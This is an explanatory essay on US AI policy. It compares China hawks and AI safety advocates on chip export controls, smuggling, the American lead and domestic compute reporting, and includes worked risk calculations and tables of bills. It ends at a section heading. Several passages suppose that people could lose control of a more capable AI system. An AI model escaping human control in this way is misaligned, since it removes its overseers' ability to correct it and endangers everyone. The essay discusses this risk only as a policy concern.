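# Where China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree on AI policy

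## China hawks, AI safety advocates and what they agree on

In Washington, China hawks and advocates of artificial intelligence (AI) safety have pressed for many of the same limits on AI, but they fear different things. China hawks treat the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the chief threat to the United States and want to deny it technology and power. AI safety advocates worry most about catastrophe from advanced AI, whoever builds it. People might lose control of a system more capable than they are, or someone might use one to make a weapon. Since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, people from both groups have defended the restrictions. They agree much less about policy on American AI.

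The labels "China hawk" and "AI safety advocate" describe what a person fears most, and people within each group disagree with one another.

### Basic terms

Much of the argument concerns compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Developers often count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip of 2022, performs almost 10²² in 100 days of continuous use. Ten thousand such chips perform almost 10²⁶. Real training runs fall short of that because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but the calculation shows why governments focus on chips when they want to influence AI. Chips are physical objects supplied by a handful of firms, and nobody can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, without a great many of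 them.

Training produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, so it can apply to weights as well as chips.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it.

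### Who the hawks are

The hawks' best-known body in Congress is the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on rivalry with China and is chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. He set out his aims for chip policy in a television interview in November 2026, excerpted in the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). He wanted to keep the newest chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, out of China, to give American companies first access, and to know where exported chips end up. He also wanted to stop smuggling and remote access, in which a Chinese firm rents chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. He wanted all this written into law so that it would survive a change of administration.

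Republican senators Tom Cotton, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts have each led a bill with the same goal. Outside Congress, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues for it. In June 2026 he and staff of FDD Action, a national security lobby group, signed the *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (Sobolik, Moore and Birenbaum, 2026), asking Congress to put chip controls into the annual defence bill.

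Hawks have criticized a Republican White House over chip controls as readily as a Democratic one. When the Trump administration eased the controls in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the move "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025).

Hawks also differ over method. Hausenloy (2025), an independent writer on AI policy, separated hawks who would "Accelerate America" from hawks who would obstruct China. The first group thinks almost any rule that slows American laboratories helps Beijing. The second cares more about China losing than about America going faster, and can therefore accept security tests and secrecy at home. Hausenloy thought that the more officials fear advanced AI itself, the more they lean towards obstruction. If he is right, safety advocates can most easily work with hawks who already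 share some of their fear.

### Who the safety advocates are

The safety side includes research institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Campaign groups take such concerns to Congress, though not always in those words. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for rules on AI. In *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, backed a bill that would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. They argued that American firms, universities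 and start-ups should not have to wait behind foreign buyers, an argument about supply that a protectionist could also support. ARI also publicised a letter supporting the bill from national security experts and former officials, as MacKenzie wrote in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

A few people hold both agendas. The conservatives of Humans First, for example, propose guardrails, export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

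Laboratory leaders fit awkwardly among AI safety advocates because they build the technology they warn about. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a Washington conference in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial reason to want to limit their access to chips. Amodei's warning may still be sincere, but this motive makes it weaker evidence of what safety advocates in general want.

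### The tech right

A third group, the tech right, consists of investors, executives and officials who oppose most AI rules. They often cite competition with China, as the hawks do, but, unlike them, may favour selling chips abroad. Hausenloy called this group accelerationists and included the investor Marc Andreessen, the White House adviser David Sacks and the company Nvidia.

Their case for exports depends on how they define winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told the same September conference that he measures success by market share. By that measure a chip sold abroad is a gain, because the buyer then builds on American technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has also said that a ban would hand the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese chipmakers, as Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported. A hawk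 like Moolenaar judges a sale by what the Chinese military can do with the chip. Axios concluded that the race with China had become a card "you can use to support almost any position".

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, is a borderline case. At that conference he argued that the United States must put beating China ahead of efforts to regulate AI safety, because the winner's values would dominate AI. He had just introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary relief from regulations. On 4 December 2026, while Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China, he defended the company. "You are not a China hawk if you're taking a chainsaw to NVIDIA," he said, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *You are not a China hawk* (2026). He added that nobody was more of a China hawk than he was. Whether to believe him depends partly on a dispute over chips at the start of 2025.

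### The January 2025 line-up

A week before Joe Biden left office, his Commerce Department published a rule called the Export Control Framework for AI Diffusion. The United States already banned sales of the best AI chips to China. The new rule also limited sales to dozens of other countries, so that Chinese buyers could not get chips through a third country. It applied to the unpublished weights of powerful AI models as well. Close allies such as France, Germany and Japan were exempt from the limits, but Poland and Estonia were not, although both are NATO members.

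Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had already asked for the rule on 2 January, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). They granted that reasonable people could differ over its complexity, but they also wanted to use it as leverage, by denying advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base and limiting closed model weights for any country that hosts Huawei's cloud computing. Sobolik also spoke in favor of controls. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) contrasted these three with another bipartisan alliance, between Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whose position was similar to Nvidia's. Five technology trade associations had written to the government about the planned rule in December, in SIIA's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024). Semafor listed no safety group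 on either side, and the public argument was about security and sales.

In a letter on 19 December 2024, before the rule came out, Cruz and Cantwell called its caps on sales to countries *other than* China "draconian". They feared that Huawei would fill the orders American firms had to refuse, as Grant explained in *Cantwell, Cruz*. They did not ask to lift the ban on sales to China.

Many hawks also came to dislike the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. In April 2025, Ricketts and Roger Wicker, now chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Trump administration to withdraw and replace it. They too gave competition with the CCP as their reason (Office of Sen. Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

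So a senator can oppose the diffusion rule and still be a China hawk. What these senators did later distinguishes them better. Ricketts led a bill against exports of chipmaking equipment, and Wicker agreed to put Cotton's anti-smuggling bill into the defence package. In December 2026 Cruz was defending Nvidia, whose exported chips Cotton's bill would monitor. On AI policy he is closer to the tech right than to Moolenaar, and not every hawk shares his view that safety rules must wait.

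### What the two camps both want

Chip controls are the oldest policy that both groups support. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced semiconductor technology to China, reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The controls did not meet all their goals, but they appear to hurt Chinese AI companies. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes compute as almost certainly America's largest single advantage over China in AI. It also cites a vice-president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, who in May 2025 named the shortage of chips and computing resources as the most severe problem. An executive may have reasons to complain about a shortage, but this account does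 come from the side the controls target.

Hawks want export controls to deny the Chinese government particular capabilities. Krishnamoorthi cited its military modernisation, surveillance state and persecution of the Uyghurs. Safety advocates can support the same controls because they leave fewer developers at the frontier, and perhaps more time to make the technology safe. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* drew this distinction and identified a weak point in the agreement, which is that people may agree that fewer actors should have powerful AI without agreeing on which ones. A few safety-minded writers reject the controls altogether. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, the forum user alesziegler argued that if superintelligence is near, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that rivalry between the US and China stands in the way. The post is minor, but its reasoning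 follows from premises that many safety advocates accept.

By late 2026 the controls had turned into three bills, and lawmakers were trying to attach all of them to the defence bill. Faisal summarised the terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026):

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (Banks) | Bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; restrict remote access |
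| Chip Security Act (Cotton) | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act (Ricketts) | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules |

Conservative groups and leading Democrats backed the bills. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. Industry groups also lobbied hard against them, with Anthropic the notable exception according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had yet to vote on a final text.

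Both groups also want action against chip smuggling. Moolenaar has pressed the government over Megaspeed, a buyer that obtained more than $12 billion of high-end chips and that investigators suspect of diverting some to China. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Hawks object to smuggling because it weakens the embargo. Safety advocates also want chips tracked because an agreement to limit AI would require knowing where the compute is. Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), found Cotton's approach too soft. She disclaimed any legal expertise, but objected that the House version lists "periodic" inspections as one option, and a smuggler who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand. She wanted random checks, as in nuclear inspections, and much shorter deadlines.

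Both camps also want to protect American laboratories from theft, though the public record on this is thinner and comes largely from one company. A thief might copy a model's weights outright. A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which is slower but needs no break-in. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Hawks want to keep American secrets from the CCP, while safety advocates have reason to fear any thief, since whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer cannot monitor it.

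### Where they part

These measures all fall on China, or on people who would supply it. The camps divide over nine other questions:

- Should American laboratories keep every month of their lead over China, or spend some of it on safety?
- Should a government that restricts chips abroad also make American firms report, license or limit large training runs at home?
- Should Congress displace the AI safety laws that California, New York and other states have passed?
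- Is it wise for American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download, run and alter?
- On what terms, if any, should the Gulf monarchies get American chips in bulk?
- Should Washington run a project of its own to build AGI?
- Should governments pause or prohibit the development of superintelligence?
- Is an AI agreement with Beijing worth seeking, given what hawks believe about its record on promises?
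- If the two governments did agree on limits, how could each check that the other was keeping them?

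## Keeping a lead over China or spending it on safety

American AI is some months ahead of Chinese AI, and most people in both camps want it to stay ahead. Hawks want to keep the lead because they expect the country with the best AI to gain power over the other. Many safety advocates value the lead because it gives developers time for safety work. A laboratory that is eight months ahead could pause for three to look for dangerous behaviour in its newest system and still finish first. The camps disagree little about how to lengthen the lead, but they do disagree about proposals to use up part of it.

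Anyone who refuses to use up any of it needs an argument for going as fast as possible. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build the strongest AI will gain a lasting advantage.
2. China is racing to be that country.
3. Caution costs time.
4. Losing to China would be worse than the risks of going fast.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and traces it through speeches by Vice President JD Vance and Senator Cruz and through OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the federal government. Several of these politicians and companies belong to the tech right or have products to sell. The hawks Hausenloy described as bent on obstructing China need not accept the argument.

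### Would a lead last?

The first premise depends on a forecast about AI research, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from its proponents' writings. They expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Progress will then no longer be limited by the pace of human experts, and whoever has the best systems will extend their lead. The leader can use those systems for weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks until it can easily disarm its rivals, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

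A lead of a few months might matter far more if automated research speeds up AI progress. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag leaves the rival with one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability.

Abiri objects that AI advantages have so far not lasted. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted more than eleven times as much private investment in 2024. Know-how still reached China through open-weight models, cheaper training methods, security breaches and researchers who changed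 jobs.

This is good evidence about the models of 2024, but the premise concerns a later period in which AI does the research. If the leader's systems are improving every week, a method that human engineers can copy in six months may be obsolete by the time they have copied it. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the sharpest critics of race talk, grants that such a "phase change" is plausible.

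The forecast also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues found that people who expect AI to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about whether its builders can control it. A hawk and a safety advocate can therefore accept the same timeline and draw opposite conclusions from it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains nothing from it, and the first premise fails however fast the technology moves.

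### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has examined the second premise most closely, concluded that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

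Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the story of a race to AGI with Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Funding levels also suggest that China is not racing to build AGI. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

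The same article describes how companies promoted the race. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling voters that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that America must win the AI war. OpenAI then named China more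 than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, and cited it in support of requests that included looser copyright rules. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he followed his essay with a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

Transformer based its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author, the outlet's editor and one other colleague. Rendall and colleagues rely on that paper too, so these sources amount to one line of research, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research institutes that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing Chinese AI, so money from people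 worried about AI risk has supported both that policy and a critique of the story behind it.

More importantly, a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and people who believe in the race have evidence of their own. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say that they want to build AGI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues from China's results. He wrote in July 2026 that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. If he is right, it may matter little whether Beijing planned to reach superintelligence or moved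 towards it unintentionally while automating factories.

Aschenbrenner's answer is harder to test because documents about China's present plans cannot refute it. His argument did not depend on China racing in 2024, since he expected the Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and mobilise later. Rendall and colleagues fear that belief in this forecast could make it come true, because American talk of dominance gives Beijing a reason to start racing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this effect at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant told her group that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life hard for people in China who argue for guardrails.

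This record strongly supports the claim that Chinese companies compete hard at the frontier, but only weakly supports the claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards superintelligence. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as still racing for more powerful models while voicing concern about them. Competition between companies is enough to make an American laboratory nervous about a delay, but it does not justify the belief that the loser will lose everything.

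### What caution costs

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

Abiri replies that China does restrain its companies. Its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. He also argues that good rules can save time. The median wait for American drug approval fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorise a product by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a scheme for testing products under supervision.

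These examples do not quite answer the premise. The drug and finance figures compare quick regulation with slow regulation, but an accelerationist wants to compare regulation with no regulation. The Baidu case even supports the third premise, because it shows that a pre-release review can take half a year. Abiri is more convincing when he says that the design of a rule matters a great deal. A company can keep training a model while it files a safety report, but it has to stop if the rule bans further training until the model passes a test.

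Many safety advocates agree that caution is slow. Rendall and colleagues state that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. Developers need time to find out why a system behaves as it does, and more time to retrain it if the answer is alarming. These advocates are asking for that delay, so they and the hawks agree on the third premise and disagree on the fourth.

### Whether losing is worse

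Marc Andreessen stated the fourth premise in an essay against safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Aschenbrenner argued more specifically that a government with superintelligence could watch and manipulate its people so thoroughly that no one could ever remove it. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also serve a dictator at home.

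They weigh three dangers of racing against it. The United States might race and lose. A state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or people might lose control of the winning system, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, who bought the newspaper page, that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. Those officials would be thinking like people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, who considered defeat worse than the risk of nuclear war.

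Defenders of speed reply that if the United States slows down and China does not, the dangerous system will still be built, possibly by less careful people. Dario Amodei made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023, saying that a pause would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. Safety advocates also worry about the least cautious developer, but they see this as a reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone.

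### A worked example

Aschenbrenner proposed a compromise between the camps in which the United States would build a healthy lead and then, if necessary, "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on safety during the most dangerous period. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China watching the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and later submitting to American safety rules. It also depends on Washington choosing to use its lead this way, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown.

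Even a government that wanted to spend its lead would have to decide how much. The figures in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose that a six-month delay for testing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%. It also raises the chance that China overtakes the United States from 10% to 25%. Let *C* stand for how bad a catastrophe would be and *O* for how bad it would be if China overtook. The delay removes 0.06 × *C* of expected harm and adds 0.15 × *O*. It pays only if

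0.06 × *C* > 0.15 × *O*, or *C* / *O* > 0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5.

The delay is therefore worth accepting only if a catastrophe would be more than 2.5 times as bad as falling behind. Someone who pictures the catastrophe as human extinction and second place as a painful loss of influence will set the ratio at 100 or more and readily accept the delay. Someone who expects second place to mean living permanently under the CCP's power may set the ratio near 1 and, by the same calculation, correctly reject it.

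The length of the lead changes the answer as well. If the first case describes a lead of eight months, a longer or shorter lead might look like this, with the benefit of testing held constant:

| American lead | Chance that China overtakes, without and with the delay | How many times worse than falling behind a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% and 10% | 0.8 |
| 8 months | 10% and 25% | 2.5 |
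| 3 months | 30% and 70% | 6.7 |

If the lead over China is a year, even someone who thinks falling behind is slightly worse than catastrophe should accept the delay for safety work. Justifying the delay takes a much stronger fear of catastrophe if the lead is only three months.

How much the testing reduces the risk matters just as much. If six months of work cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, the required ratio would rise to 15. A hawk can therefore fear catastrophe as much as a safety advocate does and still oppose a delay, because he doubts that the tests would reveal any problems or that anyone could fix them.

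The simple sum leaves out the risk that a rival is careless. To include it, we can treat the 10% and 4% as the risk of catastrophe if America finishes first, and add a separate risk if China does. If China's risk is 10%, the delay lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to only 5.5%, because China now wins a quarter of the time. The required ratio rises to 3.3. If China's risk is 20%, the overall chance falls from 11% to 8%, and the ratio is 5. At 40%, the delay does not reduce the overall risk, because the danger of more Chinese victories offsets the safety gained in America. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on how careful one believes Chinese laboratories to be, and hawks and safety advocates seldom start with the same view of that.

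### How long the lead is

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published the most detailed official estimate of the American lead on 1 May. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty. It assumed that a model's chance of completing a task rises with the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. It then compared how the capability of the best American and Chinese models had changed over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

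DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only two months. CAISI included some tests that developers could not have trained on, and the difference on those was wide. On a private software task, for example, DeepSeek scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two were nearly level on mathematics competitions. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than the developer's. Its estimate covers only released models, so the true gap could be different if laboratories have models they haven't released.

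The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the mood in Washington, where people had been reassured by a gap of six to 12 months. Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models in his newsletter Interconnects, more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Fedasiuk thought even six months was outdated.

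How China's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the task. People who compared websites built by different models ranked it first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, The Decoder reported. It also did far worse than American models on a joint US–UK test of cyberattack skills, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

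Some widely cited estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, though the Chinese state owns the paper. None of these percentages measures how long China would need to catch up, and Stanford's 2.7% covers the same spring as CAISI's estimate of eight months.

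The size of a lead in months also depends on how it is measured. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that a new Chinese model rarely matches an old American one exactly. The estimate therefore changes depending on whether an analyst counts from the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a line drawn through them all. In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI counted that as four months, but it would be nearly seven at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives as the longer trend.

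The latest report suggests the gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Estimates of the US lead over China range from almost nothing to nine months, which is too wide to settle the argument over delay. If the lead is eight months, the United States could pause for six months of testing and still be two months ahead. If the lead is closer to Lambert's estimate of three to five months, the same pause would put China ahead unless China paused too. A short lead therefore gives hawks a reason to reject any delay and safety advocates a reason to want an agreement with Beijing.

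## Chip controls abroad and compute oversight at home

Chip controls appeal to both China hawks and AI safety advocates largely because they can lengthen the American lead without requiring American labs to slow down. They work because advanced AI depends on hardware that few firms can make and that customs officers can seize. The US government could also use this dependence to monitor the largest domestic training runs, but far fewer hawks have called for that than for chip controls.

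### Why governments go after chips

AI chips are easier to keep from leaving the country than algorithms, which an engineer can memorize, because chips must be shipped and sold to a buyer with a large supply of electricity. David Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, called compute China's "principal chokepoint" in the AI race. Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States and the Netherlands have kept them out of China since 2019.

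Officials can count chips, but they may not have done so. Feith also cited an estimate that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Such a wide range suggests that nobody reliably records where chips go after the first sale.

Large training runs at home should be easier to find. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and only a handful of companies can pay for one. An official who wanted to know about every such run in the United States could ask perhaps a dozen firms, without burdening other programmers.

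The compute used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a rule with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. Distillation also lets a small model pick up abilities that a larger one needed far more compute to learn. Better methods weaken chip controls too, since each smuggled chip can do more.

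### The 10²⁶ reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied the same reporting threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, to Americans and foreigners. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report when they trained a model above that threshold, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order also directed the department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold (Federal Register, 2023).

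The clause also described the cluster for those foreign runs, a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about a month.

Under Biden's order, American developers had to answer the government's questions but did not need its permission to train models. Commerce had already collected a first round of answers when it proposed a standing rule in September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The rule would have required quarterly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, proposed it and defended it partly as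 a way to limit misuse by foreign adversaries. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalised the rule. The proposal is archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

Two Republican senators with hawkish records on China have proposed going beyond reporting requirements. In December 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether models above 10²⁶ FLOP could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI off from China. That September, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal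 proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models above the same threshold to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. Neither oversight bill became law, but they show that a hawk can support compute oversight at home without changing his views on China.

### Checks on cloud customers

Hawks are much keener to regulate American cloud companies. A Chinese lab can rent chips that it is not allowed to buy, including chips in Virginia, because BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

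Commerce tried to address this in January 2024 by proposing that cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from Biden and an earlier one that Trump signed in January 2021, the day before he left office. The idea therefore had Republican origins. Commerce did not finish this rule either, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024).

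On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, eeNews Europe (2026) reported. The bill would let Commerce require a licence for remote use of restricted chips, as it already can for shipping them. Feith wants the bill, and so does Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress to prepare for AGI. Beall asked for it in summer 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025).

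A second cloud bill has become weaker. In January, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have made companies verify their foreign customers. In June he and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. Moolenaar said in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that it would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026) describes a weaker bill, which would let companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries without breaking the laws that protect customer records.

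All of these measures put American companies under some new rule or expectation. They differ in whose AI work the government would learn about:

| Measure | Whose work the government would see | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | American developers | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Cloud customer rule, 2024 | Foreign customers | Commerce never finalised it |
| Romney bill, 2024 | American developers | Expired with that Congress |
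| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | American developers | Not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of restricted chips | Passed the House, January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Customers linked to adversaries | Introduced June 2026 |

### Is the distinction consistent?

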